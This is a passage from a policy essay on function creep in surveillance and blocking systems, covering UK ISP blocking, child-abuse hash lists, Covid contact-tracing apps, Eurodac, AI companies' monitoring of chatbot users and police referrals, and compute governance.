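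The second list came from the big Hollywood film studios. In 2010 they won a case against Newzbin, a site that helped its members download pirated films. Newzbin closed, but unknown operators beyond the reach of the English courts soon opened a nearly identical site, Newzbin2. The studios then sought an injunction against BT, which had not infringed copyright itself. They relied on section 97A of the copyright act, which Parliament had added in 2003. It lets the High Court issue an injunction against a provider that knows somebody is using its service to infringe copyright. According to *NewzBin2* (2011), a case note in a law journal, nobody had used this power before.

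Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. Their draft order, which SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reprints, described the blocking in technical terms and added that BT would comply if it used Cleanfeed, its child-protection system. According to SCL's *Newzbin Block*, the final order limited copyright blocking to customers whose service already ran through Cleanfeed.

Cleanfeed also helped the studios' legal argument. The EU's highest court was then considering whether judges could order providers to filter content generally. *Ten essential points from Newzbin2* (2011), a legal blog post from the next day, explains that Arnold distinguished his order from that case partly because BT only had to use a technical solution it "already employed for a different purpose". Volokh's cost-lowering slope mainly concerns money, but here the existing system also lowered the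 legal barrier.

BT warned that a flood of requests would follow. Arnold thought not, because each case took considerable effort and expense, so rightsholders would concentrate on the worst infringers. The blog post largely agreed with him but warned that exceptional remedies can become routine, particularly if providers stay neutral. By October 2014, film studios, record companies and the Premier League had won orders against about forty sites in three years, which was not the flood BT had predicted. A judge approved each order, but the providers had stopped opposing them and only negotiated their wording, so nobody was arguing against them, and the court was deciding most applications on paper. An unopposed application cost around £14,000 per site, and keeping track of a site's changing addresses cost another £3,600 a year.

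Arnold's 2014 judgment extended blocking to six websites that sold counterfeit Cartier, Montblanc and IWC goods. Parliament had never passed a trade-mark equivalent of section 97A, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. Counsel knew of only one possible earlier order of this kind in the EU, in Denmark.

The providers appealed, and the UK Supreme Court's *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) made the brand owners pay the reasonable cost of complying. The court saw no reason why an innocent company should pay to protect someone else's commercial interests. Each new use of the blocking systems again had a price, but the brand owners did not have to pay for the systems themselves. The law firm Wiggin quotes the court's observation that providers would bear most if not all of the cost of the systems anyway, for example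 "to block access to child abuse images". The evidence in the 2014 case suggests real values for Volokh's F and m. BT had bought Cleanfeed for a six-figure sum, while Sky, another provider, put the cost of carrying out one more copyright order at a few hundred pounds.

### Five providers under the same orders

Arnold describes how the five largest providers, which between them served about 95% of British broadband users, met the same demands with different equipment:

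| Provider | System for the IWF list | System for copyright orders |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed, from 2004 | Cleanfeed, later alongside a second system |
| Virgin | Web Blocker, then Web Blocker 2 | Web Blocker 2, after modification |
| Sky | Mohawk, from 2006 | Hawkeye, which Sky developed in 2011 for these orders alone |
| TalkTalk | Detica, from 2006 | A system it acquired in 2009 for parental controls |
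| EE | A separate system | Procera, a service that BT supplies |

Two of the five providers reused their child-protection system for copyright blocking. The other three kept theirs for child abuse images only, yet all five ended up blocking the same kinds of site. Sky spent a six-figure sum on Hawkeye although it already had Mohawk. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that without the first system the expansion would not have happened or would have cost more.

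The comparison is imperfect, though, because the case against BT came first. The 2011 blog post predicted that arguments about other providers would depend on whether they were technically able to block, and all of them had already shown that they were by enforcing the IWF list. Cleanfeed probably mattered most in the test case, where it let the judge present his order as a small step. Nobody knows how he would have ruled if no British provider had ever blocked anything. TalkTalk is also an example of creep from a different starting point, since a tool that parents could switch on for their children was later used to enforce court orders.

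### Lists that have kept to child abuse images

Rightsholders supplied their own addresses to the providers, so the IWF's list kept its single purpose even though the equipment gained a second use. In 2011 an independent panel that included senior police officers, a barrister and a social work expert found only child sexual abuse images at the addresses on that list, according to The Register's *Anti-smut boss* (2011). The IWF's best-known mistake, a misjudgement within its remit, was to list a Wikipedia page in December 2008 that showed a 1970s album cover with a photograph of a naked girl. It withdrew the entry within days.

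The strongest evidence concerns NCMEC's hash list. Concentrix (2024), a content moderation company, had nine moderators check all 538,922 images and videos on it in late 2023. The moderators reviewed every file twice, independently, against the definition in American federal law, and objected to 59. In their view, 50 did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two would not play, and in two they could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days.

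That is about one disputed file in 9,100. The low error rate matters less than the auditors' having checked every file, because a censor would need only one entry to find copies of a picture. An auditor who drew 1,000 files at random from a list of 500,000 would have a 0.2% chance of seeing any particular entry. The IWF's *Hotline audit* describes spot checks of this more limited kind, which inspectors under a retired High Court judge made on the IWF's work. Spot checks are a good way to test whether staff apply the rules consistently, but they are unlikely to find a single planted picture.

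The NCMEC audit has limits. NCMEC trained the moderators, and Concentrix donated the work, which NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) valued at $300,000. The audit report does not describe what the 50 rejected files showed. The audit covers far fewer files than the five million hashes that Jain and colleagues mentioned, so companies may use entries that no outsider has checked. It would also miss doctored images like those in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Still, it was the first audit of its kind, and it found no sign that anyone had used the list for another purpose.

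Part of the explanation is the test for inclusion. The law defines the material without reference to politics, and trained people look at each picture before it goes on the list, with three reviews at NCMEC. The IWF accepts images from the British government's police database, which would be an obvious route for a government to add other material, but it makes hashes only from pictures its own analysts have assessed, according to the IWF's *Hash List “could be game-changer” in the global fight*. Companies in the United States also use NCMEC's list by choice. NCMEC said it hoped the audit would encourage more of them to use it, and a scandal over the contents would discourage them.

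Another reason is that anyone with a new target can start a new list, which is less reassuring to people who worry about scanning in general. NCMEC created Take It Down in 2022, with its own hash list, to help teenagers remove nude pictures of themselves. That list received more than 166,000 hashes in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. The IWF keeps drawings and other non-photographic images on a separate list because many countries allow them, as the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* explains. Separate lists make it clear what each one contains, but they don't limit how many lists a scanner checks.

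Lists that police or regulators kept secret have a worse record. In 2008 the Finnish police added the website of Matti Nikki, a critic who had published many of the blocked addresses, to their child abuse list. They reasoned that his links helped people reach illegal pages, and Finland's highest administrative court upheld the block in 2013. In 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the Australian media regulator's blacklist. The published list included poker sites and a dentist's page, though the government disputed its authenticity. The public partly misunderstood the Australian case, because the debate was mostly about child abuse while the regulator's remit covered several kinds of prohibited content. The Finnish case is closer to creep, because the police used a power against abuse images on a page of criticism. In both countries the public learned what was on the list from a critic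 or a leak, whereas the IWF and NCMEC invited the people who checked theirs.

### The matching technique moves to other content

The technique itself has spread to extremist and terrorist material. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft in 2009, adapted the approach to extremist images, video and audio, and presented the result, eGLYPH, with the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, in 2016. In December of that year Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist material, which an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), now runs. GIFCT at first limited the database to material linked to groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, it expanded the database to cover footage from attackers who belonged to no listed group, and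 in 2021 it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos.

Hash matching works less well for terrorist material than for child abuse images. A picture of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it, but a propaganda video can also appear in a news report, a war-crimes archive or a post that condemns it, and its hash is the same in each. People also disagree about who is a terrorist, so the definition of the category changes, as GIFCT's did, and the database can grow a good deal without anyone breaking its rules.

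Companies made these choices themselves, under pressure from governments, but in Britain a regulator now recommends them. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) advises certain services to use hash matching against intimate images shared without consent. Its benchmark is StopNCII, a database for victims of this abuse. In November 2026 a minister laid further changes before Parliament. According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), these recommend hash matching for terrorist content, as well as software that finds uncatalogued abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such technology to "a wider range of harms". Matching in Britain is no longer entirely voluntary, because the Online Safety Act requires services to protect their users and the codes set out measures that satisfy this duty.

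Many people would welcome these new uses. Victims of intimate image abuse have a good claim to a tool that stops strangers from sharing their pictures. Ofcom also consulted in June 2025 before it decided, and an openly debated change is not function creep in Koops's sense. It still follows Volokh's cost-lowering slope, though, and each extension becomes an example for the next.

The reporting system behind the American lists has also expanded within child protection. The REPORT Act, a 2024 law, extended companies' duty to report CSAM to cover online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. NCMEC counted 158% more enticement reports and 323% more trafficking reports in 2025 than in 2024, and attributes part of the rise to the law.

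### Contact tracing in Singapore and Australia

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments built tools to find people who had been near an infected person. These tools make a better comparison than most because they had the same purpose and were built at almost the same time, but their designs and the laws governing them differed.

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a pocket token, used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. It stored the encrypted record on the device for 25 days and did not track location. People who tested positive passed their records to the health authorities, so the state held a central store of contact data. Mothership (2021) reports that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, wrote in June 2020 that only authorised contact tracers would use the data. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition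 MP said that several ministers had given such blanket assurances from at least the middle of that year.

On 4 January 2021 another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, under the Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power once, in the investigation of a murder in May 2020. They obtained nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021).

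This case does not fit the usual picture of function creep well, because nobody decided to widen the system. The general police power already covered it on the day it launched, so the ministers' promises were wrong from the start and the restraint they described never existed in law.

After a public outcry, the government admitted its error and introduced an urgent bill within a month. The law allowed the police to use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000 or two years in prison, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). An officer of at least inspector rank had to make each request, and the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it. Some MPs wanted the law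 to cover more offences, such as sexual harassment and crimes against vulnerable people. The Home Affairs ministry refused, though it agreed that the data would help to solve those offences.

The outcry does not seem to have driven people away. Take-up was 78% on 5 January and above 80% at the start of February, although these figures count people who had the app or token, whether or not they used it. In February 2024 the government announced that it had dismantled the system and deleted the contact tracing data, except for the records in the murder case, which had not helped the investigation. The police will keep those records indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

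Australia's COVIDSafe used the Bluetooth protocol that Singapore had developed, and the government also stored the data centrally. It differed mainly in its legal protections. The government launched the app on 26 April 2020 under an emergency order that protected the data, and Parliament replaced the order with an act within weeks. Under the act, anyone who collected, used or disclosed the data for anything except contact tracing faced up to five years in prison, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe privacy protections now locked in law*. The law firm Corrs (2020) noted one exception, for officials who picked up the data by accident while collecting something else and deleted it once they noticed. The act also banned forcing anyone to use the app.

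No Australian police force is known to have used COVIDSafe data. The law barring police from using it is part of the reason, but the app also found very few contacts that human tracers had missed, so detectives had little to gain from it. Western Australia provides better evidence that the law mattered. A separate state app there, SafeWA, recorded which venues people visited, and no comparable law protected its records. Police obtained them in two investigations, including one into the shooting of a former motorcycle-gang leader in December 2020, although the public had heard that the records were for contact tracing. The state legislated to stop this in June 2021.

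Apple and Google took another approach in May 2020, when they released software that public health apps could build on. Each phone broadcasts random codes that change every few minutes and records the codes it receives from other phones. A user who tests positive can choose to publish the keys behind their own codes. Other phones download these keys and check locally whether they have received any matching codes. No authority ever receives a record of who met whom, so the health ministry would have none to give the police. The drawback was that health officials could not see chains of infection either. This privacy protection also depended on Apple and Google, which could have changed the software in an update, as Apple could have with its photo scanner.

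### Eurodac

EU legislators themselves added a second use to the Eurodac database. It began operating in January 2003 and held the fingerprints of asylum seekers aged 14 and over, so that governments could tell which country had to handle a claim. A regulation adopted in 2013 let national police forces and Europol search it from July 2015, but only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after checking other databases.

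A further regulation, which has applied since June 2026, adds facial images, lowers the minimum age to six and makes the system a general tool for migration control. It also extends storage from 18 months to five years for people who cross a border irregularly. Eurodac has therefore expanded its targets, the people it covers, the recipients of its data and its retention period. Legislators made these changes openly, through the ordinary procedure and over the objections of the EU's data protection supervisor. Under a strict reading of Koops's definition, they might not count as function creep, though each regulation presented its changes as adjustments to an existing tool. No outcry like Singapore's followed, perhaps because asylum seekers do not vote in the countries that pass these laws.

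### What separates the two groups

| System | Second use | Who decided | Time after launch | Limit at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed | Blocking of copyright sites | High Court | 7 years | None in law |
| PhotoDNA's technique | Terrorist and intimate images | Companies, later a regulator | 7 years | None on the technique |
| NCMEC and IWF lists | None found | – | – | A legal definition, with human review |
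| TraceTogether | Criminal investigations | Police, under an existing power | Under 10 months | Ministers' promises |
| COVIDSafe | None known | – | – | Criminal penalties |
| Apple and Google's software | None known | – | – | No central record |
| Eurodac | Police searches, then migration control | EU legislators | 12 years | A regulation, which they amended |

Two of the systems that changed, Cleanfeed and TraceTogether, were put to new uses without a new law. Section 97A was a year older than Cleanfeed, and Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code was far older than TraceTogether. Both were general powers that covered whatever equipment or data existed, so no legislature debated the second use beforehand. Promises about purpose did not protect users from such powers, but explicit statutes did, in Australia from the beginning and in Singapore after the scandal.

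Law does not explain every case. No statute stops the IWF from listing other material, and its list has kept to its purpose because of the people who compile it, the checks on them and the fact that others can easily make their own lists. Eurodac had a statutory purpose from the start, which kept the police out for twelve years until legislators rewrote it. Law seems to work well against officials who want to use a system for something else, but poorly against a parliament that wants to do so. The Apple and Google design is better protected against both, because even legislators who wanted the central record would have had to build a different system.

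The systems also ran for different lengths of time, which complicates the comparison. COVIDSafe ran for little more than two years and TraceTogether for less than four before their governments shut them down, while Cleanfeed had run for seven years before it was put to a second use. A limit that lasts through a short emergency may be weak evidence that a similar limit would last for decades, though an early closing date also protects against new uses, and Eurodac never had one.

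These cases cannot yield a rate of function creep, since most became well known because something went wrong or people feared it would. The five British providers come closest to a fair sample, since they were chosen for their size rather than their history. Even there, the answer depends on what one counts. Two of the five child-protection systems were also used to enforce copyright, but all five companies took on copyright enforcement. Similarly, the NCMEC and IWF hash lists have kept to their original purpose, although hash matching as a technique has been put to other uses. The answer also depends on when one counts. In 2010, both Cleanfeed and Eurodac would have been classed as systems that had kept to their purpose.

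## Monitoring how people use AI models

Two of the main objections to Apple's plan and to compulsory scanning in the EU do not apply to monitoring chatbots. First, an AI company's computers must process a conversation in readable form to produce a reply, so monitoring it requires no scanner on the user's phone, bypasses no encryption and gives the company no new access. Second, the user has chosen to send the text to the company, whereas a scanner in a messaging app examines what two people are telling each other.

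Function creep is still a concern when a company can already read everything users type, because the company can change what it looks for, how long it keeps the text and whom it tells. In some ways the risk is greater than on a phone. Apple could argue that researchers would notice if its software began looking for something new, but outsiders cannot inspect the checks that run on an AI company's servers. People also tell chatbots things they would not put in a message or photograph, such as symptoms, legal troubles and half-formed plans. Employees whose firm has made one chatbot part of the job have little choice about using it.

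### From an automated flag to a police report

According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses automated systems to examine what users write and how they use their accounts. The systems include classifiers, hash lists, blocklists and models that reason about a text before judging it. They check accounts as well as single messages because a message that seems harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern.

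Trained staff then review the flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A ban may cover the same person's other accounts, and users can appeal. In a few cases, staff investigate further using structured criteria, and the company tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations.

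OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, it made just over 200 referrals to the authorities about possible violence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If the two rates held steady through the year, there were about 300 child-safety reports for every referral about violence. American law requires a company to report child sexual abuse material once it knows of it, while OpenAI sets its own criteria for referring threats of violence. Most of its reports therefore follow a legal definition, and its discretion mainly affects a few hundred cases.

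### A detector that takes written instructions

Adding a target to a hash list takes new pictures, and adding one to a conventional classifier means retraining it, because it infers the policy from examples that people have labelled. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model whose targets engineers can change by editing a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model, which anyone can download and modify for free, takes the policy together with the content it is judging and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

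OpenAI first developed the method for its own use. Its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, lets staff change the rules in a running product faster than they could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches models with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, so quick changes can also benefit users.

The model's uses extend well beyond detecting dangerous content. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which it encourages developers to adapt and extend. This is sensible advice, but following it can give a monitoring system another purpose, especially as the model can apply several policies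 to the same text at once.

Monitoring for a new subject can take more than editing the policy text. OpenAI found that the policy-driven model is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all the computing power used. OpenAI therefore puts small, fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner in fields such as biology and self-harm, and the slower model examines only what they select. Adding a sentence to the policy has no effect on conversations these classifiers don't select. Searching every chat for an unrelated subject would require training another front classifier or paying to run the large model on everything. In Volokh's terms, the cost of one more use is very low for a subject close to an existing one and moderate for a distant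 one.

Outsiders can follow changes to a written policy only if the company publishes it. OpenAI says its published texts on teenage safety do not fully reflect its internal policies.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

In 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had said its human reviewers could tell the police about users who posed an imminent threat to others. Before that report, in June 2025, the company's automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a young Canadian. Reviewers banned the account but did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, according to the Canadian police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)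 made the earlier ban widely known.

Canadian ministers summoned the company within days. In a letter to the AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems, and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had returned with a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

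O'Leary said the work on the criteria dated from several months earlier, so the shooting hastened the change but did not begin it. The change resembles Sweden's decision to replace "particular reasons to assume" a future crime with "significant risk". In both cases the purpose stayed the same, but less evidence was needed to act on it.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of loosening the test for reporting accounts to the police. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that contain violent talk, and ten belong to people who will attack somebody. A strict test that picks out four of the ten and 1% of everyone else gives the police about 104 names. A looser test that picks out eight of the ten and 5% of everyone else gives them about 508. The looser test finds twice as many attackers but reports five times as many people who would have done nothing. Many people would accept that to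 prevent a massacre, but they would want to know the real figures first, and OpenAI has not supplied them. As Rijo points out, its announcement did not break down the 200 referrals by country or agency, compare them with an earlier quarter, or count the arrests that followed.

One case that OpenAI cited as a success involved a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and a court released him on conditions that included an electronic bracelet and no contact with the boy. The referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators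 could not see whether the replies encouraged or discouraged him.

Almost all the pressure on OpenAI is to report more users to the authorities. Someone the police visit after a mistaken referral may never learn what prompted the visit, whereas a failure to report can be linked to a specific event and its victims. The Canadian federal government threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its practice, according to a headline in The Logic, a Canadian business publication. In September 2026, British Columbia sued the company for failing to alert the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

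That lawsuit could make monitoring less voluntary. The American judge who dismissed the case against Apple held that the law protected its decision not to scan. OpenAI did scan, and is in legal trouble over what it found. If courts hold companies liable only for threats they have detected, a company can reduce its risk by monitoring less. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to require monitoring, turning a company's own safety practice into a public duty.

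On 30 October 2026 OpenAI also added consequences that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who appears fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when their questions seem harmless. The company applies this rule using software that predicts users' ages, so adults are assessed too.

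OpenAI's monitoring may only partly fit Koops's definition of function creep. It began as a way to enforce the company's terms of use, and most cases still go no further than the company and the user. Now that it also supplies leads to police forces in several countries, it is arguably a different kind of system. But the change is hard to call unacknowledged, because OpenAI announced the referrals, ministers debated them and newspapers covered them. The public knows that the criteria for referral became more flexible, but not what they are.

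### Influence operations, copied models and barred countries

The same reviewers and account-level tools have other targets. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and more like a native speaker's.

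Fraud is a crime nearly everywhere, but political persuasion is not, so influence operations are a more delicate target for monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a supposed think tank in Israel. The think tank's website carried misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts because the operators had hidden who they were, and it defines such operations by their deception, whatever opinion they promote. A sincere admirer of Russia could have asked ChatGPT for the same posts. Investigators can distinguish that person from a covert operator only by looking at other accounts, other websites and the people behind them, so the company has to learn more about its users than it does when checking for CSAM. The campaign seems to have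 reached few people, so the benefit of the ban is uncertain.

Some monitoring protects the company itself. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred firms more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not offer its services, such as China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and said it had used records attached to requests to trace some accounts to individual researchers.

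Anthropic argued that copied models would lack its safeguards, so it counted its action against copying as a safety measure as well as a commercial one. Its terms had always forbidden such copying, and few people will sympathize with a rival that opens thousands of false accounts. But a company can just as easily use request records to trace a rival's researcher, a scammer or a dissident. Once it has built that ability for safety, using it to defend its market takes little extra effort.

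### How long the companies keep conversations

Anthropic may keep a business customer's chat for longer if it is flagged, storing the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. The score can therefore outlast the text by five years, when nobody could check whether the classifier was right. A flag also changes what the company may do with the text. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets users refuse to have their chats used for training, except that Anthropic may still use flagged chats to improve detection, enforce its policies or advance safety research. These uses are closely related to safety, but the flag that permits them may be mistaken.

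In June 2026 Anthropic extended data retention to customers who had specifically tried to avoid it. Businesses with sensitive data often sign a zero-retention contract, under which the AI company deletes each prompt and answer after processing it. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that from 9 June it would end zero retention for its most capable models and keep all their prompts and answers for 30 days, including when customers used the models through other companies' cloud services. It could keep text longer if the text became part of a safety investigation or if it had a legal obligation to do so.

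Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not use the models on those terms, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic relented after speaking to more than 100 business customers. From September, eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 model with zero retention while Anthropic prepared a system that would leave the logs with the customer.

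The rule had lasted less than three months. This is one of the few documented cases of monitoring being scaled back, and no court or regulator forced the change. The customers had large contracts and a rival to turn to, since OpenAI had announced in August that it would keep offering zero retention. People with personal accounts have neither advantage, and the concession did not cover them. Asylum seekers were in a similar position when the EU widened Eurodac.

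### Courts and police want the same records

Anyone with the legal power to demand an AI company's chat logs can obtain them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The newspaper wanted evidence of users obtaining its articles through the chatbot, and feared that such users would delete their conversations. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

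A private dispute about newspaper articles had thus led a court to override the deletion settings of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with it. The episode is indirect evidence about safety monitoring, because OpenAI stored most of those conversations so that users could return to them, and the plaintiffs would have asked for the logs even if nobody had ever checked them for threats. The order does show that a court can set aside a company's promise to delete data. It did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

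Police requests are also growing. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data, which Homeland Security agents obtained while investigating a child abuse website. The figures that OpenAI published for the second half of 2025 and those on its transparency page for the first half of 2026 compare as follows:

| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | Of these, OpenAI disclosed data in | January–June 2026 |
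|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, without conversations | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 in half a year. Some of the increase will reflect growth in the number of users, and a few hundred requests is few for a service of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI refused or could not meet nine of the ten emergency requests in 2025. The requests rely on general legal powers that cover any records a company holds, so no legislature had to decide that chatbot conversations should become evidence. Singapore's police gained access to contact-tracing data through a similar general power in the criminal procedure code.

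### The case for watching widely

Anthropic explained its demand for 30 days of logs by telling customers that it had seen attempted misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Willing reports that some attackers had used login credentials stolen from business customers. An attack may therefore appear to come from an honest bank with a zero-retention contract, and a check that considers each request separately would have trouble detecting it. An attacker can also divide a job into steps that look like routine programming. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

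Willing quotes Scott Dawson, chief executive of the payment firm DECTA UK, who warned that AI could intensify the arms race over fraud by making attacks faster, cheaper and more convincing. Wider monitoring could stop only some of these attacks, because an attacker can download an open model and run it on a private machine that no AI company monitors. Account-level monitoring is better suited to attackers who use a company's own model, for example through stolen credentials.

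Critics can accept all of this and still object to the logs. Companies keep everyone's conversations for 30 days to catch a few attackers, but a plaintiff, a divorce lawyer with a subpoena, or police in a country whose laws the user doesn't know can also use them as evidence. Strict internal rules on how staff use the logs don't bind any of these outsiders. The disagreement is partly about unpublished numbers, such as how many attacks the companies stopped only because they had kept the text. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 30 days is too long or too short.

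### Learning less about each user

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and another automated check looks for any remaining personal information. Analysts see only what is left, so they can learn that many people ask for help with, say, job applications, without seeing any one application.

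Clio can also help with enforcement. Anthropic used it to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation in the network broke the rules. This required tracing a group back to the accounts in it, so the privacy of aggregate analysis depends on who is allowed to do that. The summarising step also follows written instructions, and staff could as easily ask about users' politics as about their tasks. The minimum group size hides lone attackers. Aggregate analysis is therefore a good substitute for reading chats when a company wants to know how people use its model, but not when it wants to find someone planning an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

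For business customers, both companies are trying to detect patterns without holding the text. In OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the customer provides the storage, automated checks look across related interactions, and OpenAI receives a "narrowly defined safety signal" (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic's planned version keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity. That suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. If the customer is the attacker, though, the signal also needs to reach the AI company.

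These designs resemble Apple's abandoned scanner. In each, software examines content that the company does not hold and reports only its findings. They also share the scanner's weakness, because the protection depends on what counts as a finding, and the company can change that in an update. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. Even so, a subpoena to the AI company would yield far less than it does today, though one to the customer would still work. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the AI company keeps metadata, logs and safety signals.

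A company can also limit monitoring to a few grave categories, such as CSAM, imminent violence, biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's rules for users are much broader and extend to harassment and "illicit activity", but fewer cases qualify for each more serious response, from a refusal to a ban to a police referral. A company could likewise retain text only in the categories it would refer. However, a category that looks narrow in the written rules can still grow if the company lowers the threshold for acting on it, as OpenAI did when it made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, or interprets it more broadly. One of the two cases that OpenAI offered in October as evidence of disrupting "violent plots" was a cyberstalking case in Florida. Cyberstalking can precede violence, but a reader cannot tell from the announcement whether it did in this case.

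Regularly published counts of referrals by category and outcome would make such stretching visible. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or error rates for its age prediction.

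## Rules on computing power and how their scope has changed

Even AI models that now run beyond any company's monitoring had to be trained, usually on thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. Compute governance applies at the training stage. The American government has changed the scope of its rules on computing power several times since 2021.

### Why governments start with the chips

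Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large data centres are detectable because they use a great deal of power, and only about 140 of the largest class existed in 2023. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

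The paper compares chips to uranium, which governments track to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that the comparison fails at one point, because a stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium, while someone who obtains a finished AI model can use it without the chips needed to train it.

Sastry and his eighteen co-authors, who include OpenAI staff, also warned about their own proposals. They wrote that governments could use control over computing to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Reports from cloud companies could reveal what people and businesses compute, and the regulators' files would attract spies and competitors. Large firms might capture a central authority, or a government might use it to suppress dissent.

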